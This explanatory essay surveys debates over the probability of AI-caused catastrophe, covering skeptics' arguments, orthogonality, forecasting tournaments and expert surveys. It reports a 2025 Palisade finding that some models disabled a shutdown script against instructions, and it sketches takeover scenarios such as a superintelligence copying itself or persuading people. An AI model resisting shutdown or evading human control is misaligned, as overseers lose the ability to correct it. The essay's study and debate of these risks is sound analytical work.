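The best-known doubts concern language models, which learn by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, and LeCun thinks an AI would need a learned model of the world to do the same. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but are unreliable elsewhere, and that making them bigger won't fix this. Both were still skeptical of language models in 2026.

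LeCun and Marcus are skeptical of language models in particular. David Mathers points out in the comments on Chappell's basic argument that LeCun seems to think advanced AI is about ten years away, and that Marcus seems to find ten to twenty years reasonable. If language models are a dead end but researchers find something better within twenty years, superintelligence could still arrive this century.

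fergusq, the commenter who rejected Chappell's first premise, goes further. He is an AI researcher, and he thinks today's systems lack the ability to notice what they can't do and then teach themselves to do it efficiently. He sees the past decade's progress as mostly old ideas applied on a larger scale. The one major innovation he recognizes is the Transformer, the 2017 design on which language models are built. He cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up wouldn't be enough. He also gives no weight to AI companies' optimism, since a company that admitted AGI was far away might lose its investors. Mathers replies that it's hard to keep raising huge sums for something that obviously won't work. fergusq answers that investors make this kind of mistake all the time, and gives the example of a startup valued at $6.6 billion whose only product, in his view, is a wrapper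 around another company's model.

His main argument is about priors, the probabilities a person should have before looking at the specific evidence. He argues that the prior for any particular decade should be far below 1%, and that saying the coming decade is different is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

The prior for any one decade should depend on how many decades share the probability. If superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually and every decade were equally likely, a figure below 1% would require spreading the probability over more than a thousand years. The figure could also be low if fergusq supposes that superintelligence may never arrive. Chappell thinks superintelligence is more likely in decades like this one because it is unlikely to appear before AI has shown any impressive progress, or centuries afterwards. If a century passed without it,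 he would think it more likely that nobody could build it.

Suppose there's a 50% chance that superintelligence ever arrives, and an 80% chance that, if it does, it arrives within a century of the first impressive progress. The chance that it arrives within that century is then 40%, or about 4% per decade if spread evenly. fergusq replies that today's progress isn't progress towards superintelligence, and he agrees that the whole dispute depends on this claim. But to keep his probability for the coming decade at 0.1%, he would have to be at least 97.5% sure of the claim, since a 2.5% chance of being wrong, multiplied by 4%, gives 0.1%.

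He also asks for more evidence than a 1% probability requires. Suppose he starts at 1 in 1,000. If he then sees something ten times more likely in the decade when superintelligence arrives than in other decades, his probability should rise to about 1%. To reach 50%, he would need to see something about a thousand times more likely in that decade than in others. Rapid progress in AI might be the weaker kind of evidence, though nobody has a good way to measure it. Mathers thinks there probably aren't more than twenty jumps as big as the recent ones left before AGI, but he admits that he doesn't have good evidence for this.

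Some skeptics give much lower numbers. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, guesses that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years is 1 in 10 million, and says he knows of no quantitative model based on data that suggests otherwise. But without a good model, it's hard to see how he can be confident of such a low number either.

Many stories about superintelligence involve an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that such growth is unlikely to last. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress can also stall at the slowest step, such as building chips or waiting for experiments, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits.

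A defender would reply that AIs can be copied, so the number of researchers could grow faster than the problems get harder. That depends on how much further progress each improvement in AI makes possible, which nobody knows very well. Even if Thorstad is right, AI could still reach superintelligence slowly, and the third premise of Chappell's argument is that people could lose their power without a sudden jump.

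### Would a superintelligence be dangerous?

The usual argument that AI is dangerous has two premises. One is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and people wouldn't be able to control it. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

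The premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. A chess program has this skill, but it's no threat because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realize that its electricity supply and its opponent's state of mind also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon think this takes general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why an AI that can think as broadly as the general couldn't also think about whether its goals are any good.

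Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual account of AI risk, the program can work out that it would win more often if it bribed its opponent or killed everyone, but it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They would expect a superintelligence to be able to reflect on its goals and change them, since humans sometimes do.

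The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the usual argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether its goal is worth having, but doubts that it would usually change its mind. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Protecting ecosystems will usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the AI keeps its goal.

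Häggström also points out that being more intelligent makes you less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If an AI takes "better" to mean "more games of Go won," it would understand the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, but reject it as false when both lead to the same number of wins.

This argument might fail if some moral facts don't depend on anyone's goals. Häggström says that for this objection to succeed, such facts must exist, any sufficiently intelligent being must be able to discover them, and discovering them must compel it to act morally. Philosophers disagree about each of these conditions. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe, because the correct morality might favor replacing us with something happier. But Häggström admits that his own argument is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can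 have a stable final goal.

Suppose Karl starts with a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe, then decides there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would discover a morality that protects people and act on it. His estimate falls to 5%. To get down to 0.1% by this route alone, he would need to be 99% sure. Häggström doubts that we will be saved this way, and he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at somewhere around 10%.

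Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown that the risk is negligible. They say they could well be wrong somewhere, and that the stakes are high enough to make the risk worth investigating. They also think a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage. Their view on what to do about the risk seems closer to Ruth's than to Karl's.

Thorstad questions the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim mathematically, roughly by showing that in certain simplified settings, an agent that perfectly pursues a randomly chosen goal will usually prefer to keep its options open. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argues that results like these don't establish that AI would disempower humanity, because an AI might keep its options open just by staying switched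 on, and because companies don't choose its goals at random. If Thorstad is right, Karl can set aside the theorems but still needs a reason to think training won't produce a power-seeking AI.

### Would society adapt in time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world, but over decades. AI methods can improve quickly, but companies then have to turn them into useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly, because it makes mistakes.

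Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People owe most of their power to their technology, which will include AI. An AI's power depends partly on what people let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems, with tools such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They also expect organizations to try AI on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. If an AI interpreted its instructions in a disastrously literal way, someone would probably notice while the stakes were still low.

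Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. A government could improve its defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, collect reports of AI accidents, protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. They are wary of trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies never failing. Governments can build resilience without agreeing on a p(doom), an advantage for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

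Slow adoption is less reassuring if an AI is dangerous before anyone sells it. An AI company can use its own systems for research long before slower adopters, such as hospitals, start using them. Trying an AI on small tasks first also won't help if it behaves well only while it has little power.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that AI able to match people at essentially everything wouldn't be a normal technology if it arrived soon. So Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends partly on how soon such AI arrives.

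In the popular version of this argument, people would simply stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues describe a series of checkpoints. For a catastrophe to happen, people would have to build the superintelligence, give it resources, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons and then fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues don't think the later checkpoints would help much, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, copy itself onto other computers or persuade people to help it.

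Swoboda and coauthors think it is more promising to stop before anyone builds a dangerous system, but people would need to recognize the danger in advance and agree not to finish the system. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of the coauthors works, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and none of the leading AI companies joined it.

Swoboda and colleagues' answer about the later checkpoints won't convince everyone. They count planning and persuasion among the things a superintelligence does far better than people, and infer that it could get around any obstacle people put in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this assumes, without argument, that intelligence leads to power.

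Another popular argument is that AI endangers people only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and believing the hype. On this view, if we dealt with those failings, we wouldn't need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks from AI come from such failings and that reducing them would help. But someone may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. If the argument's defenders count every decision that turns out badly as a human failing, their claim is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough.

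### Do present harms deserve the attention?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is doing now, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. They think such talk creates hype, attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and directs politicians' attention to the future.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks, which isn't what you'd expect if talk of extinction had distracted him. They do accept that there can be tradeoffs. Removing biased or offensive material from training data, for example,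 might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Most of their examples are American and none is later than 2024, so they show only that distraction isn't inevitable.

Even if the critics were right that worrying about AI catastrophe leads people to neglect other problems, the probability of catastrophe would stay the same.

fergusq has a better argument about priorities. He thinks AI risk isn't neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it. He also thinks extra work would achieve little, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, says it's like trying to design airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that researchers can already study the AI systems we have, and that safety methods might take longer to develop than superintelligence does. fergusq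 says that his argument would hold even if the chance of AGI in the next decade were 1%. Chappell didn't feel he knew enough about safety research to answer.

### What AI experts think

Experts disagree sharply about AI risk. LeCun thinks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero, while Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. Field (2025) investigated the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses, a response rate of about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

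Field asked them how much they agreed with nine statements, which he based on objections that came up in earlier interviews with AI experts. These are some of the results:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
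| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

The answers tended to fall into two camps. People in one camp see AI as a controllable tool that won't have its own goals, and think the risks are overstated. Those in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and may be hard to control. The camps overlap somewhat, though. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both, which is consistent because risks can be overstated without being negligible.

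Field also asked about four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people. Among those who knew this concept fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research.

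Karl could explain the same pattern differently. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and worried people wrote much of what they read. People who know a lot of astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded his study. The safety researchers also knew slightly less about some standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could accuse them of ignorance too.

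The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten safety researchers, who both knew the concepts and were worried, may be responsible for much of the correlation.

Field tested more directly whether reading changes opinions by giving each person one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments, but it is weak because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

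### Which claims have recent results weakened?

Later evidence has weakened skeptics' claims about what AI can't do more than their other arguments. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models lack the reasoning abilities needed to produce new knowledge, and Yampolskiy's list includes the objection that AI can't generate novel plans. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics. Anyone who was confident that language models would never do this should now be less confident in predicting their limits.

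LeCun's and Marcus's criticisms are harder to test, because an AI can pass a difficult exam and still fail in unfamiliar situations or need far more examples than a child would. fergusq says that the usual tests don't measure the abilities he thinks are missing, and that even a 2025 report by worried scientists found lower success rates on realistic workplace tasks. That's a reasonable complaint, but he needs to say which results would change his mind, because otherwise no amount of progress could count against his view.

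Another objection on Yampolskiy's list is that an AI won't try to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some of OpenAI's models sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working on a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The test was artificial, and the models may have been trying only to finish the task, not to preserve themselves, but that distinction wouldn't much reassure someone who needed to shut a model down.

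Test scores can't settle whether there are moral facts that a superintelligence would obey, or whether a city should spend its money on today's problems. Better scores are also little help in predicting how quickly organizations will adopt AI, so researchers have to look at what hospitals, banks and AI companies are doing with it.

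## The case for refusing to give a probability

Ruth and Karl disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both give a probability, which some people think nobody should do. In an interview that International Business Times covered in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone, but added that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable. People who refuse to give a probability would say only that nobody knows how to estimate it.

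Some experts decline to give a probability. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Some respondents said that people know far too little to make an estimate, while three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80% and others called it low.

### Where could a number come from?

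Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, make the most detailed case for refusing to give a probability in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think people have stopped asking for evidence about p(doom), and that a forecaster can offer only three kinds: past cases, a theory, or her own judgment.

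Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. An insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which is good enough for setting a price. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, so a forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

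A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, then guess how much that is. Even if the assumption and the guess were both right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI.

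The remaining basis for a probability is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record might be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgment, but success at calling elections doesn't make her predictions about aliens credible, and her record is an especially poor guide to how well she predicts rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Her forecasts are clearly worse, but her score is almost the same. On the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of coming out ahead. On the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

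These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough on the logarithmic score, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks could in principle be caught. But the thousand questions would have to be similar enough to AI catastrophe for her skill to carry over, and nobody has that many similar questions.

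Scoring also penalizes underestimating a small probability far more than overestimating it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure to report the high end of their range. They add that the scoring rewards people for reporting the average of their possible estimates, even though the middle one might better describe what they believe. For example, Ruth's middle estimate is 0.01%, but her average is 0.96%.

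### What does a government owe its citizens?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if companies and academics bet on p(doom) without explaining themselves, but they hold governments to a higher standard. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it should explain why to everyone who would have used them. A forecaster's feeling that the risk is 5% is a weak explanation, even if the forecaster is right.

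However, someone who thinks an AI company is endangering her life could also ask the state to explain why it allows this. Drug regulators, for example, make the manufacturer show that a new medicine is safe rather than requiring the public to prove it dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they discuss why forecasts might be too high and deliberately leave out why they might be too low. Who should bear that burden doesn't determine how large the risk is.

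*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. It rejects restrictions on AI development, which it says would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asks what justifies confidence in that claim if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. The commenter adds that the risk could also be high, so policies should be helpful on balance in that case too.

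Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how big the risk is. You don't need accident statistics to know that seatbelts make driving safer. But they would still need good evidence about the direction, which is also hard to get with so few past cases and so little theory.

Another commenter points out a problem with using any p(doom) to set policy. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody does anything, then ask how much a deflection mission would lower it. AI has no similar starting point, because people have to build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. So every p(doom) includes a guess about how people will respond to the risk. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects governments to work hard on safety, a government that does less safety work because of her estimate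 has misunderstood it.

### What is the alternative to a number?

Molly Hickman, who has worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to use numbers end up using words, which are worse. "Negligible" is also a claim about probability, but a vague one. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases of this kind meant to them, their answers varied widely.

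Readers can misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism. That implies a cutoff of roughly 0.015%, so they seem to have some idea of which numbers are low.

Hickman also thinks numbers help people learn from events. She imagines someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, that person might raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. Someone who started at 10% and already thought the attack was 80% likely might move only to 10.2%.

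The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it imply an overall chance of at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times his original estimate. If he stands by his other two figures, his estimate after an attack can't be higher than 1 in 10,000. This mistake supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have spotted it if he had said "negligible" and then "a bit more worried".

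Her main example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, when a leading magazine was reporting that Russia probably wouldn't invade, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. But wars have happened before, and this question had an answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy, but they support forecasting AI's progress and its effects on the economy.

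Hickman herself says that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than finding out which events would signal danger. She gives a good reason to write down and compare probabilities, but doesn't show that anyone's probability of AI catastrophe is accurate enough to justify a law. A government could ask forecasters what would change their minds without adopting any of their numbers.

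### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen refuses on broader grounds. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radically new technology. Nobody foresaw the effects of fire or fossil fuels, or that printing would lead to the scientific revolution and, eventually, Mao's Red Book. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction by AI, is pretty unlikely.

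Cowen also argues that thoughtful people become so worried because it's easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated new society would hold together. As a result, he thinks, the longer someone argues about the future, the more pessimistic she gets. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

He anticipates being asked whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and he answers that we can't stay on the ground. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending, so people face radical uncertainty whatever they do. He adds that AI at least offers immense benefits, including help with other existential risks, and that he would rather America led its development than China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

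The blogger Scott Alexander named this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander, who puts the risk at 33%, looks for a better argument in Cowen's post on his blog, Marginal Revolution (MR), and finds three candidates, none of which satisfies him.

Cowen might mean that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. Alexander asks what we should think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. No starship has ever killed us, but that wouldn't be very comforting. You could point out that about a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone, or that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time. Choosing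 one of these comparisons over the other requires an argument.

Or Cowen might mean that catastrophe is only one of a hundred things that could happen. The aliens might kill everyone, but they might also be scientists, missionaries or long dead. Alexander replies that you can make the list as long as you like, and that adding possibilities, such as aliens who have come to deliver gingerbread for religious reasons, doesn't make you any safer.

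Finally, Cowen might mean that we should treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. It could, but nobody had done the study yet.

Alexander adds that if you know nothing about a claim, such as whether bloxors are greeblic, you should give it 50%. But if bloxors might be greeblic, blue or square, and only one of these, you can't give each option 50%. As with the cosmologist's estimate, the answer depends on how you express your ignorance. So Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't support a low number, but it doesn't support 50% either.

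Cowen never says that everything will be fine. He expects a great deal of disruption, much of it bad, and he calls AI catastrophe a distant possibility. A weaker claim than the fallacy would fit his post better, namely that when nobody can foresee the future, no particular disaster deserves special weight. Together with his point that standing still isn't an option, that claim might seem to be enough to make his case without the fallacy.

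The weaker claim is reasonable as a warning about detailed stories. If someone describes exactly how an AI will escape, which factories it will take over and what it will build there, that exact sequence is unlikely to happen. But many different stories end in catastrophe. If there were 200 equally likely futures, each would have a probability of only 0.5%, but if 20 of them ended in catastrophe, the total would be 10%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen* (2023) makes a similar objection. He thinks most outcomes are terrible once humans are no longer in control, so you can reject most of the details and still be worried. Cowen would need to show that few of the possible futures are catastrophic, and he can't do that from radical agnosticism.

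Cowen's answer about the plane has a similar gap. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% if countries race to build more powerful AI and 2% if they go more slowly. The decision would then depend on the difference of one percentage point, even though nobody could avoid the risk entirely. Cowen thinks slowing down wouldn't help because China might overtake America and countries won't cooperate. He also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. These forecasts may be sensible, but he makes them rather confidently while also holding that nobody can foresee such things.

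Cowen rests his conclusion mostly on the good record of past technologies and on his view of international politics, so he doesn't commit the crude version of the fallacy. According to the listing for EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also thinks that worried people need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he puts the burden of proof on one side, and most of the dispute is about whether he is justified in doing so.

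### Two ways of reporting a belief

Some of the disagreement may come from people using the same words for different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two sets of norms in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Under inside-view norms, you report what your own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, you first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that you can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might report a probability of cooperation near zero under the first, but 10% or 30% under the second.

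Ngo thinks Knightian norms suit questions about the distant future, because people often lack the right concepts. Someone 200 years ago trying to guess which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 could have listed every science she knew or could imagine, and she would still have missed computer science.

When people follow different norms, they talk past each other. One person says that the chance of catastrophe is 90%, meaning that in her model there are very few ways for humanity to survive. The other assumes that she has already allowed for being wrong, and he thinks nobody could be 90% sure about something so unprecedented. They argue about how predictable the future is and never get to her reasons. Ngo says that this happened repeatedly in his own debate with Yudkowsky. He recommends making claims about your model, such as "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive", because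 listeners can discuss that whatever they think about prediction. (One commenter doubts that this would settle much, since people like Cowen and Yudkowsky really do disagree about how to reason.)

Ngo also describes a habit that can make a risk look small. Suppose someone can see how AI would lead to catastrophe in 9% of futures and how it would turn out well in 31%, but can't make sense of the other 60%. People in this position often add the 60% to whichever outcome they think doesn't need proving. They report a p(doom) of 9% if they think catastrophe needs proving, and 69% if they think safety does. Ngo calls this unprincipled, and it is part of why he advises against reporting credences on such questions at all.

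The 60% needs its own estimate. Another commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* points out that this estimate has to come from whatever she would believe without her model.

### The persuasion tournament

If nobody can justify a number alone, perhaps good forecasters and experts could reach one together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how 169 people took part in four stages over four months. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate near-term predictions.

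The organizers wanted people to share what they knew, so they also rewarded written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, so for the long-range questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Researchers have found that this works as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that with so little evidence about AI catastrophe, reciprocal scoring would reward people for agreeing with the crowd.

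These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter below | Median | Upper quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

Both medians fall within Chappell's range, though his range also covers risks other than AI. But the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during months of discussion.

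The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, which helps explain why neither side could persuade the other with arguments about AI.

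By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary of the results, says that both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
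| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The true figure was 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

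The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. That rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also correctly predict human survival every time until an extinction occurred.

### What the surveys measure

The other main source of numbers is a series of surveys, begun in 2016, in which the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 edition, the median answer was 5%. The latest edition came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median answer was 10% and their average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question,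 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median has doubled, but opinion may have changed much less. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People probably like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people in the middle change their answers.

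AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, of which it analyzed 1,580. About 760 people gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is under 4% of those invited. Worried people may have been more eager to reply, or researchers at leading AI companies may have been too busy to reply. Portfolio says researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for people to invite.

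Some people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined invitations to the 2023 survey because of its questions. Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already believed in AI doom.

Asking researchers in a different way gives a different impression. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarizes another survey, in which a team sorted thousands of written responses from AI researchers by the concerns they mentioned. Existential risk wasn't among the ten most common, and only 3% of researchers were most worried about it. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can think there's a 10% chance of extinction one day and still worry more about misinformation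 now, but a headline based on either alone would be misleading.

More answers don't necessarily mean more evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and the title gives the result. Language models learn from what people write, including about AI risk, so their answers are hardly independent of one another.

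### Can a good record on AI support a forecast for 2100?

The tournament's results may favor the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the experts were less surprised by AI. They gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability the superforecasters gave. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results probably have the same main cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1.

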